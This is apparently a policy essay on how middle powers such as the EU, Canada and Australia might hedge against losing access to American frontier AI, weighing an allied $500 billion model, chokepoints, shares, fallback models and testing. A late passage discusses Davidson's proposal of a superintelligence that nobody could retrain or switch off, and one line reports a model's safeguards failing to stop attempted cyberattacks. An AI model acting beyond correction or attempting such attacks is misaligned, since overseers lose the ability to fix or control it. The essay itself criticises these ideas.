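Leicht bases his estimate on the computing power that one major American lab is already scheduled to get. The project would need less for serving customers, since it would have none at first, but perhaps more for research. He estimates that it would need 3 million chips, costing $92,000 to $100,000 each, including a share of the building. He warns that these numbers could be off by a lot, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

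Some of the smaller items do not add up. Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he mentions, $5 million to $8 million a year, they would cost less than $5 billion over four years. His $3 billion for electricity looks too low, because 5.5 gigawatts running for one year uses about 48 terawatt-hours, which would cost nearly $4 billion at $80 a megawatt-hour. Neither error matters much, because chips and data centres make up more than half the total. The $80 billion for what he calls "a package of bribes" is a guess about politics, and without it the total would be about $420 billion.

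The coalition could afford to spend $125 billion a year on a frontier model, which is about half a per cent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia. If the project worked, the governments would own a valuable company. The difficulty is persuading finance ministers to borrow that much for something that might not work and has no obvious customers.

The price also rises with time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Leicht said that six months' delay would add at least $100 billion, bringing the price to about $600 billion by December 2026. He did not calculate this figure, but based it on his expectation that chips will become harder to buy, that American labs will pull further ahead and share less, and that Washington will become more alert to the threat. The true increase could be larger. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative*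 estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year, and Woodward and Rogoyski give a range of 2 to 3.5 times. If the whole budget grew at those rates, $500 billion would become $700 billion to $940 billion in six months, though salaries and political payments probably would not rise that fast.

### Who would join and who would decide

Leicht's ideal coalition consists of the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. He expects the UK, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first, because they still hope to get more from Washington on their own. The EU, Canada and Australia would begin, and the others could join later. The United States could also tempt members to leave. If it offered the UK large data centres and an exemption from export controls, Leicht doubts that the UK would refuse. He therefore wants members to commit most of their money,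 people and infrastructure at the outset, with no way of getting them back.

A company organised like an American lab would do the research, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company. This is meant to keep ministers out of technical decisions. But Europeans already quarrel over much smaller projects. Brookings describes disputes over where to put the computers, whose national champion should lead, who should pay and who should get the jobs. Leicht would spread offices and data centres among the members, which might win support but would not make the company easier to run.

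More serious disputes would begin once the model worked. If it could find flaws in almost any software, the French intelligence services might want to exploit them, while German officials might want to repair them and Canadian officials might want to delay the model until it was safer. Leicht explains who would talk to the company but not whose view would prevail. If France hosted the model and could switch it off, Canada would depend on Paris instead of Washington. A treaty could reduce this problem by giving every member a copy of the weights to run on its own computers, but thieves would then have more places to steal them from.

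### How the United States might respond

The project would need American help to get started. It would rely on Nvidia's chips, and its engineers would want American coding agents, which already do much of the work in the leading labs. The US government could withhold both. It could also retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence about Ukraine, and Leicht admits that no clever AI policy would prevent that.

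Brookings expects the United States to react in some way even to a much more modest joint effort, perhaps by attaching conditions to licences for advanced chips. It cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Under the draft, countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

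Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If the United States blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold the chipmaking machines, materials and memory that Nvidia's suppliers need, and Nvidia would then lobby Washington to back down. But in *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj observes that ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines gave Europe almost no leverage in past negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure. A united coalition might do better than the Netherlands did alone, but without Japan and Korea, which Leicht expects to stay out at first, the shield would again consist mainly of ASML.

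Leicht also hopes that Americans will not take the project seriously until it has its chips. That is hard to reconcile with raising the money, because ministers would have to convince their parliaments, but not Washington, that the project could match the best American labs.

### Whether the project could catch up

Tom Davidson does not recommend that middle powers develop frontier AI, because catching up with the United States "seems very hard". His Forethought post is mostly about bargaining for access and gives this point only a sentence, but a good deal of evidence supports it. Money has not been enough even for American companies. Leicht notes that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and that Meta's expensive superintelligence lab is still in trouble.

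The Oxford Martin School's summary of the blueprint is more optimistic. It says middle powers could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling the computing power they have, are planning or could soon get, though keeping up with the frontier afterwards would probably take significantly more investment.

Keeping up looks like the harder part. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an older Nvidia chip. Each of the project's 3 million chips would equal a little over two H100s, so together they would equal about 40 per cent of that total. But world capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If that continued for two more years, the same chips would equal less than 4 per cent of the total.

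Coding agents could widen the gap further. Suppose an American lab advances 1.9 times as fast as before for two years, the rate METR estimated for Anthropic, while the project, without good agents, continues at the old pace. The project would fall behind by another 1.8 years of progress at the old pace, or about 11 months at the lab's faster pace. Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing competing ones. Leicht would have the project spend heavily on whatever agents were on sale, then replace them with its own as soon as possible.

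Leicht thinks the project could have a rudimentary model, a few months behind the best, within months of switching on its first large computers. A frontier model might take about two years if all went well. He expects it to be useful for about three months before something better appeared. American companies pay for the next model partly with revenue from the last, but the project would have few customers outside government. He would subsidise it like a defence contractor and perhaps push domestic firms to use its models. The $500 billion covers four years, and he does not say what a fifth year would cost.

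### Whether having the model would prevent the loss

Leicht thinks a model slightly behind the frontier would not protect a country from the danger that justifies building it. If the United States withholds the best models, and wealth and power depend on having them, a second-best model would help little. If the United States keeps selling them, buying access is cheaper than building a model. Withholding would also make it harder to stay close behind the frontier, because engineers could not copy, or even observe, models that only American agencies used.

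This leaves out intermediate cases, where a weaker fallback model would make it easier to refuse Washington's terms. Leicht himself suggested in February that European allies could share a weaker developer such as Mistral in case someone cut them off. Such a model is reasonable insurance against pressure, but it would do little against a country about to gain a permanent lead.

An allied frontier model might also face American hostility. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, suggested presenting an allied open-source model to Washington as a welcome alternative to Chinese ones. Leicht replied that if such a model stayed four months behind the American frontier, every terrorist group would get each new American capability four months later. American companies would also have only four months to charge for their exclusive models.

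Even a model as good as the best might not prevent an economic loss. If AI systems did most of the work, a country's output would depend on both how good they were and how many it could run. The United States has 75 per cent of the world's computing power and Europe has 5 per cent, so the United States could run 15 copies of an equally good model for every one in Europe. Leicht's project is cheaper than an American company partly because it would not serve the public for most of the four years. Using its model across the coalition's economies would take many more chips, probably from Nvidia. German factories would also take as long to reorganise as before.

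The project would do more for cyber defence, where a better model matters a great deal and a security agency needs far fewer copies than a whole economy. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible where a few excellent AI systems are enough. It is least plausible in the explosive-growth scenario that makes the project seem urgent.

### The danger of adding a competitor

A successful project could make AI more dangerous for everyone. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against racing to build AGI, argues that if Western countries speed up to beat China, China will speed up too and both sides will neglect safety. An allied project would start behind, so its managers would be under pressure to skip tests that might delay it. It would also recruit people for the secrets they knew, which would spread dangerous methods. If the United States and China later wanted to slow down, they would have to persuade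 a third bloc that had just spent $500 billion on catching up.

Davidson lists similar drawbacks to having more strong powers, including a greater risk of war and more difficulty controlling bioweapons. He adds that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner.

One reply is that many developers are already in the race, so another would add only modestly to the risk. If ten developers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18 per cent. An eleventh would raise it to about 20 per cent. This calculation leaves out how the other developers would react, however, and they would react most to a competitor that was close behind or level with them. The objection therefore becomes more serious the better the project does.

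Davidson also sees benefits in stronger middle powers. A failure of American democracy would do less damage in a world with several other capable democracies, and those countries might press the superpowers to slow down. He is not arguing for more frontier labs, and middle powers could get some of these benefits in other ways. But a bloc with its own frontier project could offer to pause it, which would give the bloc more to trade in talks about slowing down.

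*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together, without adding a rival. The paper argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving development to technology companies or single states, but accepts that the necessary institutions may take years or decades to build. The project would suit a country worried about an arms race much better than one worried about the United States, because the United States would still be in charge.

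### A fallback that gets harder to use

Leicht would start the project only if governments became willing to pay for it and an alliance with the United States had failed. In that alliance, the United States would make the models and its partners would supply data centres, machinery and factories in return for access. He thinks this would be more efficient, and that middle powers have not yet properly tried it.

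Leicht would treat US restrictions on chip exports, even to data centres in allied countries, as one sign that an adoption-first strategy is failing. If the coalition waited for that sign before building a frontier model, it could no longer buy the 3 million chips it needs. The project is most feasible while the United States is still willing to sell them, which is also when finance ministers will see the least need for it. Winter-Levy and colleagues warn more generally that countries that wait for total clarity may find they have waited too long.

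guywj proposes building the coalition now but using it first to bargain for access, with the model as a later option. Since American offers to individual members could wreck either plan, bargaining would be a cheap test of whether the coalition could hold together. It is not free, though. On Leicht's figures, a year of bargaining would raise the price of the project from $500 billion to $700 billion. For a coalition otherwise determined to build, bargaining first would save money on average only if it had at least a 29 per cent chance of making the model unnecessary. The year would also give Washington more time to restrict the chips.

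## Hedging when the future is uncertain

A middle power has to set its AI budget before it knows how fast AI will change the economy or whether foreign suppliers will keep selling AI to it. It could only adopt AI, adopt AI and also pay for some protection, or join its allies in building a frontier model. The table gives invented payoffs for each choice, on a scale where adopting AI in a normal world is worth 100.

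| Strategy (invented payoffs) | Normal world | Explosive world, open access | Explosive world, closed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt only | 100 | 300 | 20 |
| Adopt and hedge | 95 | 295 | 120 |
| Allied frontier model that succeeds | 80 | 240 | 250 |
| Allied frontier model that falls short | 80 | 240 | 60 |

### Choosing without knowing which world will come

One rule is to pick the strategy with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by each world's probability. A government might give the normal world a 60 per cent chance, the open explosive world 30 per cent and the closed one 10 per cent. Adopting alone is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 300 + 0.1 × 20, or 152. Hedging is worth 157.5, and a successful allied model 145.

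Hedging loses 5 points in the normal and open worlds and saves 100 in the closed one. If p is the chance of the closed world, hedging beats adopting alone when 100p is greater than 5(1 − p), or when p is above about 4.8 per cent. Suppose Ege Erdil is right about the one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion, and suppose explosive growth would follow. If suppliers then shut middle powers out in a quarter of cases, the closed world would have a 5 per cent chance, just above the threshold. The threshold is this low only because the hedge loses few points in the other worlds and saves many in the closed one. A hedge that lost 15 points and saved 40 would be worthwhile only if the closed world's chance were above about 27 per cent.

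Building is justified only at a higher probability of the closed world than hedging requires. A successful allied model scores 15 points lower than hedging in the normal world and 55 lower in the open explosive world, but 130 higher in the closed one. If the probability of the open explosive world is fixed at 30 per cent and that of the closed world is p, a successful model beats hedging when 130p > 15(0.7 − p) + 55 × 0.3, which means p must exceed about 18.6 per cent. If the model falls short, hedging is better in every world, so a project with an even chance of success would beat hedging only if the closed world were more than 54 per cent likely.

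Another rule, least regret, does not use probabilities. Regret is the gap between what a strategy yields and what the best strategy would have yielded in the same world, and the rule picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 230 points for adoption alone, 130 for hedging and 60 for building an allied model, whether or not the model succeeds. The rule therefore favours building, even if the project has only a 1 per cent chance of success. This makes it a poor guide to spending $500 billion, though it is useful for showing how much a government could lose by choosing the wrong strategy.

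Neither calculation includes the possibility of switching strategy later. If the closed world has a 20 per cent chance and the open one 30 per cent, building a successful model now is worth 162 and hedging 160. But the hedge may keep a team of researchers together and a site connected to the grid, so that the allies can start building when the danger grows. If their late model yielded 200 in the closed world, hedging first would be worth 176, more than either fixed choice. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to keep their options open where the right choice is unclear, but this option would disappear if the United States stopped selling the chips, and hedging would again be worth 160.

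### Bargaining for access

*Import Imperatives* identifies three risks for a country that buys its AI abroad: suppliers may raise prices, ration sales, or cut the country off. Leicht thinks a country that can switch suppliers is protected from most price rises. Rationing is harder to guard against because a country cannot stockpile AI as it can oil, though it helps to buy from data centres in several places, such as Norway and the Gulf. No country can fully protect itself from a cut-off, because running its whole economy on its own models and computers as a precaution would bankrupt it.

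Hosting American data centres is most useful as a hedge against rationed access to the best AI models. Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, want Britain to offer American developers good terms for building data centres there in return for guaranteed access to their best models. The developers have a reason to agree, because they are short of sites, power and public tolerance for data centres at home. But Britain would have to offer a good deal. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19 per cent less in Britain than in the United States, mainly because it waits ten months longer for a grid connection.

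A hosting deal protects much less against a cut-off, because an American developer must obey American export law wherever its chips are. Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreign customers had no contractual remedy when they lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Coleman and Lawrence hope that companies with investments in Britain would lobby Washington on Britain's behalf, while Caffarra calls such bargains "a recipe for further capture". A host country could protect itself better with a clause that let it run open-weight models on the chips if the developer withdrew its own.

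Chokepoints in the chip supply are more useful against a cut-off. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider them valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the futures that are most dangerous for middle powers. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Leicht suggests that a country should find a bottleneck between AI progress and its effects on the world, and organise its economic and foreign policy around it. Creating a new chokepoint can take decades, but protecting an existing one may cost a country little beyond research funding and some lost sales.

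How quickly an embargo would do damage also matters. Every new AI chip needs memory, so a Korean embargo on memory could hold up production within months. ASML's machines last for years, so a Dutch embargo would at first only stop chipmakers from expanding. If an American lab planned to expand its computing power 3.3-fold in a year, in line with recent global growth, a year without new chips would leave it with about 30 per cent of what it had planned. The threat is serious, but the lab would still have its existing chips, and its AI might help other firms learn to make the missing parts.

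Brookings argues that middle powers should make the mutual dependence more visible, so that both sides have a reason for restraint, instead of using these supplies to apply pressure. Pressure, it argues, would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, which gives Washington a say in how other countries use their chokepoints. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's main levers give it limited influence. Chokepoints therefore seem more useful for deterring a cut-off than for reversing one.

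Shares in AI companies protect against a different loss, because they pay best when the sellers of AI keep most of the gains and the users do worst. A German public fund that owned part of a monopolist would get back some of what the company charged German factories. If a country with an annual output of $2 trillion held $100 billion in shares, it would gain 45 per cent of a year's output if they rose tenfold and lose 5 per cent if they became worthless.

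Davidson's Forethought post suggests investing billions or even trillions in return for guarantees of access. A company short of capital might agree, but Washington could override the guarantee. Shares are therefore a better hedge against an explosive world where access is open but expensive than against one where access is closed.

### Limiting the damage

Open-weight models on domestic computers would let a country keep essential services running without anyone's permission. Coleman and Lawrence propose that Britain have enough computing capacity under its own legal and operational control to run critical public, scientific and national security systems through an interruption. That capacity would cost far less than moving the whole economy onto domestic computers. Brookings also proposes joint stockpiles of advanced chips, which, unlike access to next year's models, a country can store.

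The hedge would have helped during the suspension of June 2026. It would help less if AI progress were explosive and the leading models were closed, because the fallback could soon be badly out of date. Woodward and Rogoyski find that open-weight models are more capable than people commonly assume, but also more politically exposed, since most of the best are Chinese.

Switching models is also risky. The developer of Kimi K3 warns that the model may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, and in government tests its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A hospital should not use such a model for the first time on the day its usual one becomes unavailable. It could run some of its systems on the fallback for a day every few months, which would take some staff time but let staff find out which tasks the fallback could not do.

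Expertise in testing models is relatively cheap and would be useful however AI develops. Testers can tell a government whether an open-weight model is good enough for its tax office, and whether a new closed model endangers its banks. They might also help police an agreement to slow AI down. The United States and China would each need to know that the other was not secretly training new models, and Coleman and Lawrence compare this kind of policing to a speed camera.

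But testers need access to models. Coleman and Lawrence report that the June export controls cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, even though it had been given early access to Claude Mythos. It lost access again in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), American officials wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first.

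The White House dropped the request within about three weeks (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The institute's skill probably made that lobbying easier, but had not prevented the request. Without early access, the testers could still examine open-weight models, and closed ones after release, but they would lose the early warning, which matters most in a fast takeoff. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, said in October that superintelligent AI could emerge within 12 months.

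Allies could pool AI capacity without building a frontier model. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, computers and testing, while each country controls its own applications. They would concentrate on systems such as power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers may reject a Chinese supplier however low its price. Members would get access in proportion to their contributions, and a supermajority would approve large spending so that no single country could block it.

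This is the most expensive hedge. Brookings expects it to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national schemes can plausibly supply tens of billions. Governments could cover part of the gap with money they already spend. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Moving 1 per cent of that to shared AI systems would give the makers of those systems €20 billion in annual sales, twice the public money behind the EU's planned gigafactories.

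Pooling could fail as Gaia-X did. That project tried to build a European cloud and data network, but it had little capital and nobody was responsible for a product. It spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Airbus, by contrast, was a company with a balance sheet and binding orders from customers. Pooling is also slow. The first EU gigafactories should open around mid-2028, and Japan's Noetra project plans a model for robots around 2030, so the hedge would probably come too late for an early takeoff.

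Several of these hedges could fail together because they depend on American goodwill. A single order from Washington could shut down the models in a hosted data centre, end the testers' early access and stop chip deliveries to a pooled project. A government with all three might therefore overestimate its protection. Downloaded weights and chips already in the country would remain usable after such an order, so they are worth including even though downloadable models are weaker than hosted ones.

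### How adoption cuts both ways

Davidson counts adoption as a hedge because it makes a country costlier to cut off, but adoption also increases the country's own losses from a cut-off. If Canada paid American companies $10 billion a year for AI that was worth $100 billion to its economy, a cut-off would cost the companies $10 billion in sales and Canada $90 billion, net of the fees it saved. If Canada doubled its use, both losses would double. The companies would have a stronger reason to object to a cut-off, but Canada's loss would still be nine times theirs.

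The companies might lose less than the value of their Canadian sales, because while computing power is scarce they could sell the freed capacity to someone else. Canada's loss would probably grow over time, because switching suppliers gets harder. Brookings describes how data accumulates in a supplier's systems and workers learn skills that suit only one platform, until governments become reluctant to disrupt services people rely on.

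Canada can improve its position by making its systems easy to move to other models. If it had a fallback that was worth $70 billion a year and cost $10 billion to run, a cut-off would cost Canada $30 billion instead of $90 billion, while the American companies would lose as much as before. Heavy adoption is therefore a much better hedge when a country can change models quickly. Keeping systems portable costs money every year because engineers have to maintain connections to models they may never use, but it also helps hold down prices.

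### Davidson's two-stage plan

Davidson proposes the most ambitious scheme for a middle power. He expects American companies will probably develop superintelligence and the United States will, by default, dominate everyone else. Under his plan, middle powers would keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI is improving rapidly, then use it to obtain a lasting guarantee. Success at either stage would be enough, because the guarantee would protect a country that fell behind, and one that stayed strong would not need it.

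In the first stage, middle powers take advantage of America's need for allies. It is unclear whether the United States or China would develop superintelligence first, or win the industrial expansion that might follow. Davidson wants allies to support the United States and insist in return on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. Besides hosting data centres, adopting AI and buying shares, they would build factories, robots and solar panels. Those with nuclear weapons would make sure their arsenals could survive a first strike.

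If the United States refused, the allies would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Davidson sees no other credible alternative to begging for access, because China is the only other country with AI near the frontier. He admits that the idea is far outside what politicians would now consider.

China might welcome the offer. Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety* reports that a Chinese academic has urged Beijing to make its products indispensable to markets such as the EU. But relying on those products would create another dependence, and Beijing has proposed AI export controls of its own. Chatham House says siding with either superpower is "not a hedge" but a bet on that country's continued willingness and ability to provide access. Leicht accepts that some middle powers may do well by playing the two sides off against each other, but firmly prefers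 the United States as a partner.

The threat is also least believable from the countries whose supplies matter most. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces to defend them, partly against China. Davidson's list of middle powers includes Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and is claimed by China as its territory. If Washington believed the threat, it might cut the allies off sooner. A milder version would be easier to carry out. Japan could keep Chinese open-weight models running in its offices, and refuse American requests to remove them, without selling China anything.

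Davidson also suggests a measure for a later and more desperate time, when the United States might no longer need its allies and might break its promise of access. The allies could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if it did. This would make the promise more credible, but a false alarm, a hacker or a reckless minister could then start a war. Using the switches could also hurt the allies themselves, because their hospitals might depend on the same data centres.

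The second stage is for middle powers that see the United States heading for total dominance anyway. They would first ask for a pause in AI development. If that failed, or when the pause ended, they would demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help the United States or China crush other countries. The United States could still outgrow every other economy, which would leave other countries relatively weak, but their citizens could be very rich and live free of American interference.

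Davidson argues that Washington might agree because it would give up little it wants. It could still get rich and defend itself, and in return other countries would trade with it and leave its data centres alone. But he acknowledges that the promise would bind only if the United States could not attack middle powers however hard it tried, including by retraining the AI, switching it off or building a stronger one. The main objection is that it would therefore have to hand political and military power to AI permanently, which Americans might reasonably consider insane.

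Such a handover would also be dangerous for the middle powers. If nobody could retrain the AI, nobody could correct flaws from its training, which would be as permanent as the promise. Foreign inspectors also could not easily check the promise, because they would have to establish that no group of people and other AIs could ever overpower the system. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

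Even an AI that perfectly obeyed a rule against crushing other countries would need a definition of "crush". It might refuse to invade South Korea but still help Washington threaten to cut off South Korea's supply of AI unless the country changed its privacy laws. Davidson's alternative is to train superintelligence to also guarantee equal access to frontier AI, which would address that threat but require the United States to give up much more.

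The plan is more useful as a guide to what middle powers should do now. They lose leverage as the leader pulls ahead, so Davidson wants them to start with small demands. They could ask to see the written rules that govern how powerful AI behaves in the American government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. These requests are easy to make, and a government could defend them without believing in superintelligence. But they would not restrain a leader that later decided to rewrite the rules.

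### Governments that already hedge

Britain is funding several hedges. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies, and £130 million for two cyber-defence schemes. Together these come to £310 million, or about 0.01 per cent of annual national output. The package also includes a laboratory for detecting biological threats, which will use up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits will give British scientists good models cheaply, but the laboratory will need a fallback, as hospitals do.

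In November the government's Sovereign AI unit and the British Business Bank also invested in Fractile, which is developing AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment sees such companies as a possible source of leverage as well as growth. Saran's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (2026) reports new funding to give open-source AI developers access to computers.

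Japan's hedge builds on its strength in manufacturing. Noetra, which has attracted investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots that could make Japanese industry more valuable whoever leads in general AI. Brookings points out that the project will train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. South Korea already controls a chokepoint in memory chips and is also paying rival groups of companies to develop national models. Epoch AI added four Korean models to its list of notable models in the first half of 2026. They are not as good as the best American and Chinese models, but they could still serve as a fallback.

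### Signs that should change the mix

A government is more likely to act on a warning if it has decided beforehand what would count as one. Otherwise each new restriction will look like an isolated dispute, and officials with programmes to protect will have a reason to wait.

| Sign | What it suggests | How to change the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers wait months longer than American ones for general models | Access is closing | Buy more domestic computing capacity and rehearse with fallback models |
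| The United States restricts chips for data centres in allied countries | The chance to build is disappearing | Decide on an allied model at once, or drop it and protect chokepoints |
| Large, ordinary organisations reorganise around AI in two or three years | Explosive growth is likelier | Speed up adoption and spend more on hedges |
| Fallback models fail at a growing share of critical tasks | The frontier premium is rising | Negotiate access for the uses that need the best models |
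| One company pulls far ahead and raises its prices | Sellers will keep more of the gains | Buy shares and support competing suppliers |
| Open models keep up through another jump at the frontier | The closed world is less likely | Move money from hedges to adoption |

One sign should rarely decide the strategy. A government might give the closed world a 5 per cent chance, the open explosive world 30 per cent and the normal world 65 per cent. It then sees a sign three times as likely in the closed world as in either of the others. The chance of the closed world rises to about 14 per cent, and hedging is still the best choice under the invented payoffs. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 32 per cent, enough to favour an allied model if the project were sure to succeed. If the project had only an even chance of success, hedging would still be better.

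The signs must be independent for this to work. If one American order restricts both models and chips, the two restrictions count as one piece of evidence about Washington's intentions. The British testers' loss of access in September was a warning. Its return in October was a reason to reverse only part of the adjustment, because the White House had shown twice in four months that it was willing to cut them off.
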